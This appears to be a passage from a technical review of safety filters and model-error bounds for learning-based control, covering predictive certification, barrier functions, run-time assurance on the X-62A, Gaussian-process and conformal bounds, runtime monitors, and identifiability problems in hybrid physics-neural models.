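In this design, the learned part is a model inside a predictive controller. A network trained by reinforcement learning usually outputs an action directly, and there may be no cost function to put into an optimiser. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, kept the tube and replaced the cost with the distance from the action u_L that the learned controller proposes:

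minimise |u_L − u|, subject to a safe plan starting with u

If a safe plan can start with the action u_L, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest action that can start a safe plan. Under the weakest assumptions, the filter may find no plan. The proof still covers these cases, because the software then follows the rest of the last plan it found, which leads to a terminal set where a known controller takes over.

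They simulated a mass on a spring, using a model whose parameters were 20% wrong. An input designed to produce informative data would have broken the limits within the first few steps. The filter prevented this, and changed the input only near the edge of the safe set. The guarantee is probabilistic because they computed the tube from 600 random measurements instead of a known W. They put the probability that the tube is valid at 0.97.

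A predictive filter can often work with a short plan. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car, which needs only a short plan to check that it can still brake, but a much longer one to drive comfortably.

Engineers have two other common ways to build a filter. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* finds the largest safe set by working backward from the states that break the limits. Suppose the scooter's motor can apply at most 0.2. From a tilt x, the worst next tilt under full torque is 1.2x − 0.2 + 0.1, which is within 1 only if x is at most 0.917. To be within 0.917 after one step, x must be at most 0.847. Repeating this calculation lowers the limit toward 0.5. Above 0.5, the motor may be too weak to keep the tilt within 1.

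A *control barrier function* b is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. The filter requires

b(x_next) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x))

where α(b) is at most b, so that b can shrink but never become negative. With a strong motor, b = 1 − |x| and α(b) = b/2 would work. At a tilt of 0.8, b is 0.2 and may fall to 0.1, so the next tilt can be at most 0.9. After allowing 0.1 for the residual, the filter needs a torque of at least 0.16 against the tilt. With the weak motor, this b is no longer valid, because at a tilt of 0.9 even full torque can't satisfy the condition. Finding a valid b is the hard part for most nonlinear plants.

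The table summarises how Schoellig and colleagues compare the costs.

| Filter | Work in advance | Work at every step | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Calculate the largest safe set on a grid | Look up the stored result | The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Barrier function | Find a valid b | Solve a small problem that looks one step ahead | No general method finds b automatically, and the safe set is usually smaller than necessary |
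| Predictive filter | Find a small terminal set | Plan N steps ahead | The planning has to finish in time, and a nonlinear plant makes the search nonconvex |

Computing reachability on a grid with 100 values per variable takes 10,000 points for a scooter described by its tilt and tilting speed, and 10²⁴ for a drone with 12 state variables. Engineers therefore use reachability mainly for small systems, or approximate it with another neural network, whose errors they then have to check.

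### Backup controllers in aircraft

Aviation engineers call a related arrangement *run-time assurance*. A monitor watches an unverified primary controller and hands control to a simpler, verified backup when necessary. The basic version, Simplex, predicts the state one step ahead. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) defines the filter as passing the primary controller's action if the predicted state is in the safe set and applying the backup's action otherwise.

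The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

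The main attraction of run-time assurance for a learned controller is that engineers don't have to verify the network. Commercial aviation requires strict evidence about any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would take some 114,000 years to fly that many hours. Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying the assurance mechanism gets no harder as the primary controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the work when the primary controller changes. They still want some confidence in the primary controller, and regard run-time assurance as an addition to it.

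The X-62A, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, uses this approach in flight. According to The Air Current, its "safety trips" monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, they disengage the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and transfer control to a human safety pilot. Engineers showed that the system worked in the late 1990s and did not change it when they installed machine-learning controllers in 2022. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve.

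The teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Those flights led to the first dogfights between an AI-controlled aircraft and a human-piloted F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. In April 2026, AI agents used an infrared sensor to carry out 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). A second programme that month tested further protocols for keeping agents within the operator's limits, according to ExecutiveGov.

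These flights are good evidence that a trusted backup lets engineers test unverified controllers on a fast jet. They are weaker evidence about the backup, because a successful intercept doesn't test the monitor if it never had to step in. The X-62A also depends on a human pilot after the switch, and a small drone or a chemical reactor may not have one.

A backup also restricts the primary controller, which can act freely only in states from which the backup is certain to recover. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarge this set of states for mobile robots by choosing among several backup controllers during operation. Their design maintained safety when they injected faults, and it protected a robot whose controller had learned by imitation. They also note that filters that optimise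 each action can cause chattering, where the action switches rapidly back and forth.

Someone also has to decide which limits to monitor. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examines the possible hazards of a neural-network autopilot flying in formation under an assurance system that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. The filter can't prevent a hazard that nobody listed, and neither can the rule-based checks on software agents that a later section covers.

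### When the error set is too large or wrong

The larger W is, the more these guarantees restrict the controller's plans. If the scooter's residual could be as large as 0.5, the tube would widen to 0.714 and planned tilts would have to stay within 0.286, even if the real residual were almost always tiny. With a bound of 0.7, the only permitted plan would end exactly upright. Above that, Ω is empty and the method can't approve any action. Stronger feedback would narrow the tube, but only if the motor can supply the torque. If the motor is limited to 0.2, any larger residual can overpower it.

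If W is too small, the software will still find plans, but they may not be safe. Suppose the engineer assumes a limit of 0.1 and the residual reaches 0.3. A planned tilt of 0.9 can then become a real tilt of 1.2, and there may be no acceptable plan from there. Every filter above has the same weakness, since each needs a model and a statement of its error.

One way to address the first problem is to start with a cautiously large W and shrink it as data arrive. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) does this with *set-membership estimation*, which discards every parameter value inconsistent with the measurements. Suppose the scooter's residual is ax + w, where x is the tilt, a is an unknown constant between −0.08 and 0.08, and the disturbance w is at most 0.02 in size. The total residual is then at most 0.1 for tilts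 up to 1. At a tilt of 0.8, the software measures a residual of 0.032, so 0.8a must lie between 0.012 and 0.052, and a between 0.015 and 0.065. If the model uses the middle value, 0.04, its remaining error for tilts up to 1 is at most 0.025 + 0.02 = 0.045, less than half the original bound of 0.1.

The set of possible parameters can only shrink, so the safe set never gets smaller. Didier and colleagues simulated chains of masses connected by springs of unknown stiffness. With three masses, the filter could initially guarantee safety for 62% of the states within the limits, and this rose to 75% after 30 seconds of data. With eight masses, it rose from 24% to 48%. Expanding the terminal set to include states the filter had already found safe raised the figures to 79% and 53%. The 2018 filter, with all the uncertainty in one fixed W, covered 38% of the states with three masses, and the team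 couldn't compute its invariant set with eight.

Computation time remains a problem. The simulated controller acted every 200 milliseconds. Each step took an average of 6 milliseconds to compute with three masses and 340 milliseconds with eight, so the larger example was too slow for real time.

The method also depends on w staying within its bound. If a is zero but a gust makes w equal 0.05, the same calculation at a tilt of 0.8 gives a range for a from 0.0375 to 0.0875. The software therefore discards the true value, zero, and never restores it. Later measurements may reveal the mistake if no remaining value fits them, but the filter may approve unsafe actions before then.

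Enlarging W doesn't help with Gaussian noise, which, as mentioned earlier, has no upper limit. Wabersich and colleagues therefore replace the hard limit with a probability:

Pr(x_k is within the limits) ≥ p, for every step k

The engineer sets how cautious the filter is by choosing p. But the condition applies to each step separately, so with p = 0.99 and ten steps per second, it allows an average of up to six violations a minute. The filter still needs a set that contains the model's error, but now only with a chosen probability.

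## Where does the bound on model error come from?

For the scooter, the set containing the model's error was an invented interval from −0.1 to 0.1. On a real machine, an engineer can measure the error only at states the machine has visited, and has to make assumptions about the error everywhere else. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. The methods below differ mainly in what they assume.

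### Measurements and a slope limit

Suppose an engineer has trained a residual network r̂ and measured the true residual at points z₁ to z_n, where z combines the state and the action. The measurements y_i are wrong by at most ν. If the true residual has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_r, and the network one of at most L_n, then at any point z

|r(z) − r̂(z)| ≤ |y_i − r̂(z_i)| + ν + (L_r + L_n)|z − z_i|

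Neither function can change much over a short distance, so the error near a measured point can't be much larger than the error at that point. This bound is deterministic.

Suppose a scooter has one input and the measurements are 0.1 apart, so every state is within 0.05 of a measurement. If the largest observed error is 0.02, ν is 0.01, L_r is 1 and L_n is 0.4, the bound is 0.02 + 0.01 + 1.4 × 0.05 = 0.1. The slopes L_r and L_n contribute 0.07 of this, so measuring more densely would help more than training the network better.

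Dense measurement becomes impractical as inputs are added. If each input has a unit range, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 needs about 10 points for one input, 1,000 for three and 10¹² for twelve. A typical drone model has twelve state variables. At 100 measurements per second, the three-input grid takes ten seconds and the twelve-input grid takes about 317 years. The twelve-input grid also gives a looser bound, because the center of a cell is 0.17 from the nearest measurement, compared with 0.05 for one input. The machine would also have to visit every grid point, including the dangerous ones.

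Physical knowledge helps most by removing inputs. If the unknown force on a landing drone depends only on height, vertical speed and thrust, the engineer needs 1,000 grid points. This assumption can be false. When Neural-Lander flew over the edge of a table, the force also depended on horizontal position. Good equations also leave a flatter residual. If its slopes are half as steep, the grid spacing can double, which reduces the number of points by a factor of 4,096 in twelve dimensions.

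The network's constant L_n can come from its weights, as with spectral normalization, but L_r has to come from physics or from a simulator that the engineer trusts.

### Set membership

The same two assumptions also bound the residual directly, without a network. Every measurement limits what the residual can be elsewhere, and the engineer keeps the tightest limits:

max over i of (y_i − ν − L_r|z − z_i|) ≤ r(z) ≤ min over i of (y_i + ν + L_r|z − z_i|)

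This is set-membership estimation again, but for a function of unknown shape instead of the unknown constant in the previous section. Suppose L_r is 0.5, ν is 0.01, and the scooter's residual measures 0.05 at a tilt of 0.4 and 0.08 at a tilt of 0.5. At a tilt of 0.45, the residual must then lie between 0.045 and 0.085.

Suppose the second measurement had been 0.15. The first measurement implies that the residual at 0.5 is at most 0.11, and the second implies that it is at least 0.14. No function satisfies both bounds, so L_r or ν must be too small. Data can refute a slope limit this way but can never confirm one, because the residual could spike between two measurements.

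If physics supplies the form of the equation, a few coefficients determine the model everywhere, so the engineer doesn't need a grid. Schoellig and colleagues show how to turn bounds on the coefficients of a linear model into a disturbance set. Suppose the scooter's factor of 1.2 is wrong by at most 0.03, the torque's coefficient is wrong by at most 0.02, and outside disturbances are at most 0.05. With tilt and torque both limited to 1, the total error is at most 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.1. However, even for linear systems, the amount of data needed to estimate the coefficients can be exponential in the worst case.

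### Gaussian processes

Hard bounds are often too wide to be useful, so many researchers accept a small probability of being wrong. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. The engineer chooses a *kernel* κ(z, z′), which sets how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated. After n measurements, standard formulas give a prediction μ_n(z) and a standard deviation σ_n(z) at every point. The guarantee then has the form

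|f(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ β_n σ_n(z) for every z and n, with probability at least 1 − δ

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use the multiplier

β_n = B + 4R √(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ))

R is the noise level, and γ_n measures how much n measurements could reveal about the function. B is an upper limit on the function's norm in the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, the space of functions that can be built from the kernel. The norm measures complexity and grows as a function gets taller and more wiggly. With R = 0.1, γ_n = 10 and δ = 0.05, β_n is 2.5 if B is 1 and 6.5 if B is 5.

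Berkenkamp and colleagues start from a hybrid model, with known equations h and an unknown error g, and a controller that is safe in a small region. They place a grid on the state space and check at each point that a Lyapunov function v falls:

v(μ_n) + L_v β_n σ_n < v(x) − Lτ

The left side is the largest value v could have after the next step. On the right, τ is the grid's cell size and L limits how fast the change in v can vary, so the last term accounts for the states between grid points. The largest region that passes the check is safe under the current controller. The algorithm then measures the plant where the model is least certain inside that region, updates the model and controller, and repeats.

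With probability at least 1 − δ, the region the algorithm computes is always inside the true safe region and no experiment takes the plant out of it. The idealised algorithm has also been proven to eventually explore as much as one given a nearly exact model of the dynamics from the start.

The test was a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to catch it beyond a certain angle. The known equations used too low a mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region had grown well beyond its initial size, a small neural network controlled the pendulum much better than the initial controller had, and the pendulum had never fallen.

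The experiment doesn't quite match the theorem, because the team found the theoretical multiplier too conservative and set β_n to 2. They acknowledge that the bound then holds with high probability for each state separately, not for all states together. If each interval has a 95% chance of being right, about 50 in 1,000 will be wrong, but a Lyapunov argument needs v to fall at every state in the region. They also say that the grid check suffers from the curse of dimensionality, so the difficulty that high dimensions cause for sampling reappears here in computation.

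### A confident wrong answer

The standard deviation σ_n depends on the kernel, the noise level and where the measurements were taken, but not on the measured values. A surprising measurement therefore doesn't widen the error bars unless the engineer refits the kernel.

The most common kernel is exp(−|z − z′|²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how far the correlation reaches. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and a single noise-free measurement, the standard deviation at a distance of 0.1 from the measurement is 0.80 if ℓ is 0.1, and 0.10 if ℓ is 1. Assuming the longer length scale makes the error bars eight times smaller with no extra data.

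Schoellig and colleagues use a car on unknown terrain to show how a learned model can be wrong and still report little uncertainty. The true height at position p is 0.01 cos(18p), and the car has noisy measurements of it except in one stretch. A regression that uses the right periodic functions predicts the hills in that stretch accurately. A Gaussian process with a well-tuned kernel doesn't predict those hills, but it gives wide error bars there. With the wrong functions or a badly chosen kernel, both methods predict the wrong terrain with narrow error bars.

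The hills are only one centimetre high, if p and the height are in metres, but their slope reaches 0.18, or about 10 degrees, which is enough for gravity to accelerate the car at 1.7 metres per second squared. A model that smooths them away therefore has a large force error even though its height error is tiny.

In a second example, the car has to keep to a speed limit of 0.6, and the controller leaves a margin of β standard deviations. With β = 0, the car broke the limit. Raising β to 2 stopped the violations but made the driving less efficient, and adding data in the gap recovered much of the efficiency. This worked because the kernel suited the terrain. If σ is eight times too small, the bound is still too small after doubling β.

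### Can anyone check the assumptions?

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) criticises SafeOpt, a popular family of algorithms that tune a controller on the real machine and try only parameters that a Gaussian process predicts are safe. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation had replaced the theoretical β_n with a constant, usually 2, and so lost the safety guarantee. In their simulations, using a constant caused significant violations of the bounds even in fairly benign settings.

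Newer formulas for β_n fix that problem, since they are easy to compute and give bounds only slightly wider than the usual constants do. Their more serious objection is that the formulas need B, and they know of no way to derive a limit on this norm from what engineers typically know about a machine. When they gave the algorithm a B that was too small, it tried unsafe settings. Measurements can't supply the limit either, because a finite set of them can show that the norm is at least some value but can't rule out a larger one.

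*Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review, also calls this problem largely unsolved. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimated the norm from data with a statistical guarantee, and used the estimate to tune controllers safely on simulators and a real inverted pendulum. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) also proposes a way to estimate the norm from samples, and notes that a concrete bound is still rarely available in practice. These estimates are useful, but each needs a further assumption to rule out a spike that no sample has hit.

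Fiedler and colleagues prefer to drop B. Their algorithm uses a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit to decide which settings are safe, as in set membership, and uses the Gaussian process only to choose among them. A bad kernel can then lead to wasted experiments but not unsafe ones. In the longer paper behind this work, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the algorithm also outperformed existing methods on several kinds of function. Nobody can confirm a Lipschitz constant from finite data either. But unlike a norm of 5, it is a statement about the machine, such as "this force changes by at most 3 newtons per centimetre", so an engineer can argue about whether it is right.

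### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* bounds the error without a kernel or a slope limit. The engineer records the size of the network's error on each point in a set of data held out from training. With 99 such errors, the 90th smallest is an upper bound on the next error with probability at least 0.9, provided that all 100 errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is, but larger errors give a larger bound.

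A control loop breaks this assumption in several ways. Successive measurements are correlated, the wind changes, and a controller that starts using the new bound will visit different states. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) works out what this costs when some calibration points get more weight than others. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the result as

probability of coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i d_TV(Z, Zⁱ)

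Here w̃_i is the normalised weight of calibration point i. Z is the whole sequence of data, Zⁱ is the same sequence with point i and the new point swapped, and d_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions of Z and Zⁱ assign to the same event. If the sum is 0.15, a nominal 90% guarantee becomes 75%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends giving recent data more weight, which makes the sum smaller if recent conditions resemble current ones. But calculating the sum requires knowing how the new data will be distributed.

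### Neural Barriers

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, October 2026) describes a drone controller that uses such weights. Its forerunner, described in *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025), learned a residual network during flight and put the network's prediction into a barrier function. Flying in a wind of 18 km/h, the drone kept further from an obstacle after meeting the wind once, but the controller treated the prediction as exact. The 2026 controller adds an error bound D and requires the barrier condition to hold for every residual within D of the prediction. If the prediction error stays within D with probability 1 − α, the drone stays safe with at least that probability. The controller retrains the network about twice a second, updates D ten times a second and acts at 100 Hz.

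The difficulty is that no sensor measures the residual. One version of D uses an estimate, which subtracts the nominal model's prediction from the change in measured state divided by the time step. The other version comes from a theorem that uses errors in predicted states. Suppose two predictions one second apart are both within q of the truth, and the residual error changes at a rate of at most L. The residual error can then be at most 2q + L/2, since a larger one would take too long to fade and would push the predicted state too far off. Adding a term for the network's own slope L_h gives

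D = L/2 + (L_h + 2)q

With L = 1 and q = 0.01, the L/2 term is 0.5 and dominates the bound, partly because the argument uses a one-second window. A window of h seconds would replace 2q + L/2 with 2q/h + Lh/2, which is only 0.2 for h = 0.2. The proof and the algorithm also seem mismatched, because the proof follows a predicted trajectory for at least a second while the algorithm calibrates q on predictions over a single sampling interval.

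In simulation, a robot had to follow a circle that lay inside an obstacle, so only the barrier kept it out. Pan and colleagues set the target coverage at just 60% because a higher value made the controller too cautious at the start. With the estimated residuals, online coverage ranged from 57% to 67%, and no trial had a collision. When the disturbance varied over time, the robot stayed 0.36 metres from a single obstacle on average, compared with 1.59 metres for a worst-case controller without a network. With the theorem's D, the distance was 2.62 metres, so in this test the better-justified bound kept the robot even farther from the obstacle than the worst-case controller did.

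They then flew a 38-gram quadrotor in a figure of eight around two obstacles, in a wind of 7.6 metres per second from three fans. These flights used a 90% target and the estimated residuals. The table gives averages over five trials.

| Controller | Average distance to obstacle (m) | Time too close |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case barrier, no network | 0.27 | 0.06% |
| Adaptive barriers with a fixed formula for the residual | 0.06 | 53% |
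| Neural Barrier, adapting after 4 seconds of data | 0.18 | 1.43% |
| Neural Barrier, adapting after 20 seconds of data | 0.16 | 0.38% |
| Neural Barrier, pre-trained in one stage | 0.14 | 0.41% |
| Neural Barrier, pre-trained in two stages | 0.12 | 1.38% |

The network let the drone fly closer to the obstacles and was far safer than the older adaptive barriers, but it broke the limit more often than the worst-case controller.

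Pan and colleagues say the guarantee holds "at all time", but conformal prediction provides a weaker guarantee. Coverage of 90% applies to each prediction separately, so the error could exceed D for 15 seconds of a 150-second flight. They also state the weighted guarantee as 1 − α, leaving out the sum that accounts for changing conditions. The lack of collisions at 60% coverage reflects well on the controller, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

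### Checking the model while it runs

If nobody can confirm an error bound in advance, software can at least watch for violations. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives such a monitor from a proof that every run of the model is safe. During operation, the monitor checks whether the model could have produced the second of two successive measurements from the first. If it could, the safety proof also applies to the new state, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains for a self-driving car.

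For the scooter, the monitor would be

|x_next − 1.2x − u| ≤ 0.1

At a tilt of 0.5 with a torque of −0.45, the next tilt must be between 0.05 and 0.25. A reading of 0.3 means the model is wrong.

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, demonstrates this with a bouncing ball. He models the ball as leaving the ground as fast as it arrived, and proves that it never rises above its starting height. The proof is correct, but any real ball loses speed when it bounces, so it violates the monitor the first time it lands.

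Sensor noise makes slow changes harder to detect. In an example from *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018), the model assumes that another aircraft flies at constant speed, and that speed is measured with an error of up to 0.1. Two readings of the same speed can therefore differ by up to 0.2. Suppose the readings are 0.45, 0.58 and 0.70. Each differs from the one before by less than 0.2, so a monitor that compares only neighbouring readings raises no alarm. But the first two readings together put the speed between 0.48 and 0.55, and the third puts it at 0.60 or more. A monitor that keeps this running interval, which is again set-membership estimation, detects that the constant-speed assumption is false.

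### Does the alarm come in time?

The safety guarantee depends on whether the controller or the model is wrong. If the controller proposes a bad action, the monitor can replace it before it reaches the motor, and Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system remains safe. The monitor can detect a wrong model only from what the plant has already done. For this case, they prove that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had taken over when the violation began, which is no longer possible once the monitor detects the violation.

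Suppose a gust pushes the scooter's residual to 0.3 instead of 0.1. At a tilt of 0.3, with the usual feedback, the next tilt is 0.39, so the monitor raises the alarm well before the tilt reaches the limit of 1. If the controller had planned a tilt of 0.9, the scooter would already be past the limit when the alarm came. An early alarm also doesn't help if the gust is stronger than the motor.

A conformal bound has a similar delay. Neural Barriers calibrated D on about 120 recent samples, or one second of flight. Ignoring the weights, about 12 of these must have large errors before the 90% bound rises, which takes a tenth of a second. The next update of D may take another tenth. The figure of eight required speeds of up to about 0.7 metres per second, so the drone could travel about 15 cm in that time.

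A monitor therefore needs a safety margin to cover whatever happens before the alarm, and a backup that still works when the model is wrong. To provide both, the engineer needs a second, looser bound on model error for abnormal conditions, such as the strongest wind in which the drone is allowed to fly.

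## How can a residual network undermine the physical model?

An error bound limits how large a residual network's mistakes can be, but not how abruptly they change from one state to the next. It also does not guarantee that the equations the network corrects still describe the physics. A hybrid model can therefore predict very accurately on test data and still lead to a worse controller than the equations alone.

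### Small errors with steep slopes

The scooter's tilt follows x_next = 1.2x + u + r(x). Suppose an engineer trains a network r̂ to predict the residual and subtracts its prediction in the controller, so that u = −0.9x − r̂(x). The closed loop is then

x_next = 0.3x + e(x), with e = r − r̂

Suppose the network leaves an error of e(x) = 0.02 sin(50x). The error's magnitude never exceeds 0.02, a fifth of the original bound, so the network reduces the guaranteed bound on the final tilt from 0.143 degrees to 0.02/0.7, or about 0.029 degrees.

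But the slope of e at zero is 0.02 × 50 = 1, so the slope of the whole loop there is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. A scooter that is almost upright now moves away from upright until it comes to rest about 0.028 degrees to one side. If the error were −0.02 sin(100x), the loop's slope at zero would be −1.7, and the scooter would end up alternating at every step between 0.015 degrees on one side and 0.015 degrees on the other.

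No rider would notice either of these errors, but a machine that must position parts precisely might be useless with one. Steep errors do more damage where the software relies on slopes. An optimiser that follows a wrong slope chooses a bad operating point, and the Neural-Lander drone crashed when its designers left out the limit on the network's slope.

Test data may not reveal the problem. If the engineer measured the residual at multiples of π/50, or about every 0.063 degrees, the error 0.02 sin(50x) would be exactly zero at every measurement.

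To prove that the tilt settles at zero, the engineer needs a limit on the error relative to the tilt:

|e(x)| ≤ k|x|, and so |x_next| ≤ (0.3 + k)|x|

Any k below 0.7 is enough, but the sine has k = 1. Control engineers call the reasoning behind this condition a *small-gain* argument. The loop without the network turns an error into a tilt at most 1/0.7 times as large, and the tilt produces a new error at most k times as large. If k/0.7 is below one, the effect shrinks with each trip around the loop.

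If the error is zero at zero tilt, k can be the sum of the slope limits for the true residual and the network. Schoellig and colleagues also mention a more precise tool, *local sector bounds* on the network's activation functions. For any input z, the ratio tanh(z)/z lies between 0 and 1. If z stays between −2 and 2, the ratio lies between 0.48 and 1. Such bounds keep more information about the network than a single Lipschitz constant, so they can be enough to prove stability when the constant is too crude.

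### Many splits fit equally well

If the engineer does not know the factor 1.2 exactly, they may fit it together with the network, so that the model predicts ax + u + r̂(x). Changing a from 1.2 to 0.5 and adding 0.7x to the network's output leaves every prediction the same, so no amount of data can distinguish the two versions. Yet with a = 0.5, the physical equation alone describes a scooter that rights itself with the motor off. Györök (2025), in *Orthogonal Projection-Based Regularization for Efficient Model Augmentation*, calls such additive models overparametrized and warns that the physical part may lose its interpretability.

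A proof that uses only the error of the complete model is unaffected, but the two-model predictive controller described earlier is affected because it checks safety with the nominal equation alone. If training has moved a to 0.5, the set W must cover 0.7x plus the original residual, a total of up to 0.8 for tilts up to 1. Even with feedback that restores the factor of 0.3, the tube would extend 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 degrees on each side, and the controller couldn't approve any plan. Keeping the old W of 0.1 would be worse, because the controller would then approve plans using a false bound.

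Serial hybrids have the same problem. Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning*, examine a standard equation for the carbon dioxide that an ecosystem gives off:

respiration = R_b × Q^((T − T_ref)/10)

Q is the factor by which respiration rises for every ten degrees of warming, and a network computes the base rate R_b from weather data. If temperature T is one of the network's inputs, training can multiply the network's output by c^((T − T_ref)/10) and divide Q by c, for any positive c, without changing the prediction.

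Cohrs and colleagues generated data with Q = 1.5 and fitted the hybrid to 100 datasets at each of several sizes. The estimates of Q averaged between 2.1 and 2.3, and more data hardly narrowed their spread. They warn that such a limited range is easy to mistake for a real finding, though it comes only from the starting value, the network's design and the first steps of training. When they removed temperature from the network's inputs, the estimates converged to 1.5 as the datasets grew.

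Training several networks from different random starts is a common check on uncertainty, but it may miss the problem because the networks can agree closely on a quantity that the data don't determine. Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, studied a hybrid model of the global water and carbon cycles. Data from satellites and weather stations constrain total evaporation from land, but not the fraction that passes through plants. Ten networks trained in the usual way agreed on that fraction to within 0.031. The team then trained ten more with an extra term that pushed their estimates apart without disturbing the fit to the data. These disagreed by 0.491, although each fitted the test data better than the worst of the original ten.

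### Keeping the physics in the equations

The simplest remedy is to set the parameters of the nominal equations before training and never refit them. The equations keep their meaning, but any errors in the parameters remain. Fitting the equations first and the network afterwards doesn't solve this, because fitting incomplete equations can give badly wrong parameters. In *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020) simulated two substances that diffuse and react, then fitted equations that left out the reaction. The estimated diffusion rates were wrong by 67.6% on average.

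Their method, APHYNITY, fits both parts together and chooses the split with the smallest network contribution:

minimise ‖F_a‖, subject to F_p + F_a matching the data

F_p is the physical part, F_a is the network, and ‖F_a‖ measures the size of the network's output over the training data. Penalizing ‖F_a‖ cut the parameter error to 2.3%, compared with 6.39% for a hybrid trained without the penalty. When the physical equations already included the reaction, the network's contribution shrank almost to zero.

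Yin and colleagues prove that the split is unique if every possible dynamics has exactly one nearest member in the family of physical models. Closed, convex families meet this condition under the usual squared-error measure. But the nearest model need not be the true one. Suppose the scooter's factor is 1.2, its residual is 0.1x³, and the data cover tilts from −1 to 1 evenly. The nearest equation of the form ax then has a = 1.26, because a slightly larger slope approximates part of the cubic term. If the data covered only tilts up to half a degree in either direction, a would be 1.215, so the "physical" parameter depends on the range of tilts in the data.

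The inaccurate factor may be worth accepting for control. With a = 1.26, the part left for the network is 0.1x³ − 0.06x, which never exceeds 0.04, so the tube can be much narrower than with the true factor. But the inaccurate factor is less useful to an engineer who wants to know the scooter's real properties.

Another remedy is to penalise overlap between the network and the equations, whatever the network's size. *Physics-Guided Neural Networks for Feedforward Control* (2022) describes a penalty that shrinks only the network outputs that the physical model could have produced. *Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System* (2023) applies this penalty to a medical X-ray machine and reports that computing the overlap once, from the best physical fit, works as well as updating it during training.

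When the equations are fixed and linear in their parameters, making the network's contribution as small as possible also removes its overlap with the physical model. The two remedies can give different results when software also has to discover the equations. In *OrthoReg*, Richter and Kilbertus (2026) consider methods that pick a few terms from a library of candidates such as x² and sin x. To keep the list short, these methods penalise large coefficients, which shrinks even the correct ones, and the network then fills part of the gap. In their counterexample, the truth is the sum of two library terms. With a coefficient penalty of 0.2 and a weight of 1 on the network's size, the best solution gives each term a coefficient of 0.8 instead of 1. The network supplies another 0.1 of each, and the last 0.1 remains unexplained.

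OrthoReg therefore multiplies the network's output by each library term, averages the product over the data, and penalises the square of that average. On a simulated pendulum with forces missing from the library, this made the error in predicted rates of change outside the training conditions almost 400 times smaller than with the size penalty. It also found the correct terms more reliably. But the error in predicted positions under the training conditions was about 12 times larger. In another test outside those conditions, neither hybrid predicted positions better than a model that always outputs zero. The theorem limits the overlap only on the sampled states, so the network can still imitate the equations elsewhere.

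Penalties can distort physical parameters too. When Cohrs and colleagues randomly switched off connections during training, a common way to prevent overfitting, the hybrid overestimated Q on small datasets even when temperature wasn't a network input. Their remedy, *double machine learning*, estimates Q separately. One model predicts the logarithm of respiration from the season, and another predicts temperature from the season. Subtracting these predictions from the data leaves the variations that the season doesn't explain, and the slope between them gives log Q. Small errors in the two models barely affect the slope. On measurements from an Austrian site, the method gave about 1.41, in line with published values, while the hybrid with temperature as a network input gave 2.8. The method assumes that the team has included every common cause of temperature and respiration, which the data can't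 confirm.

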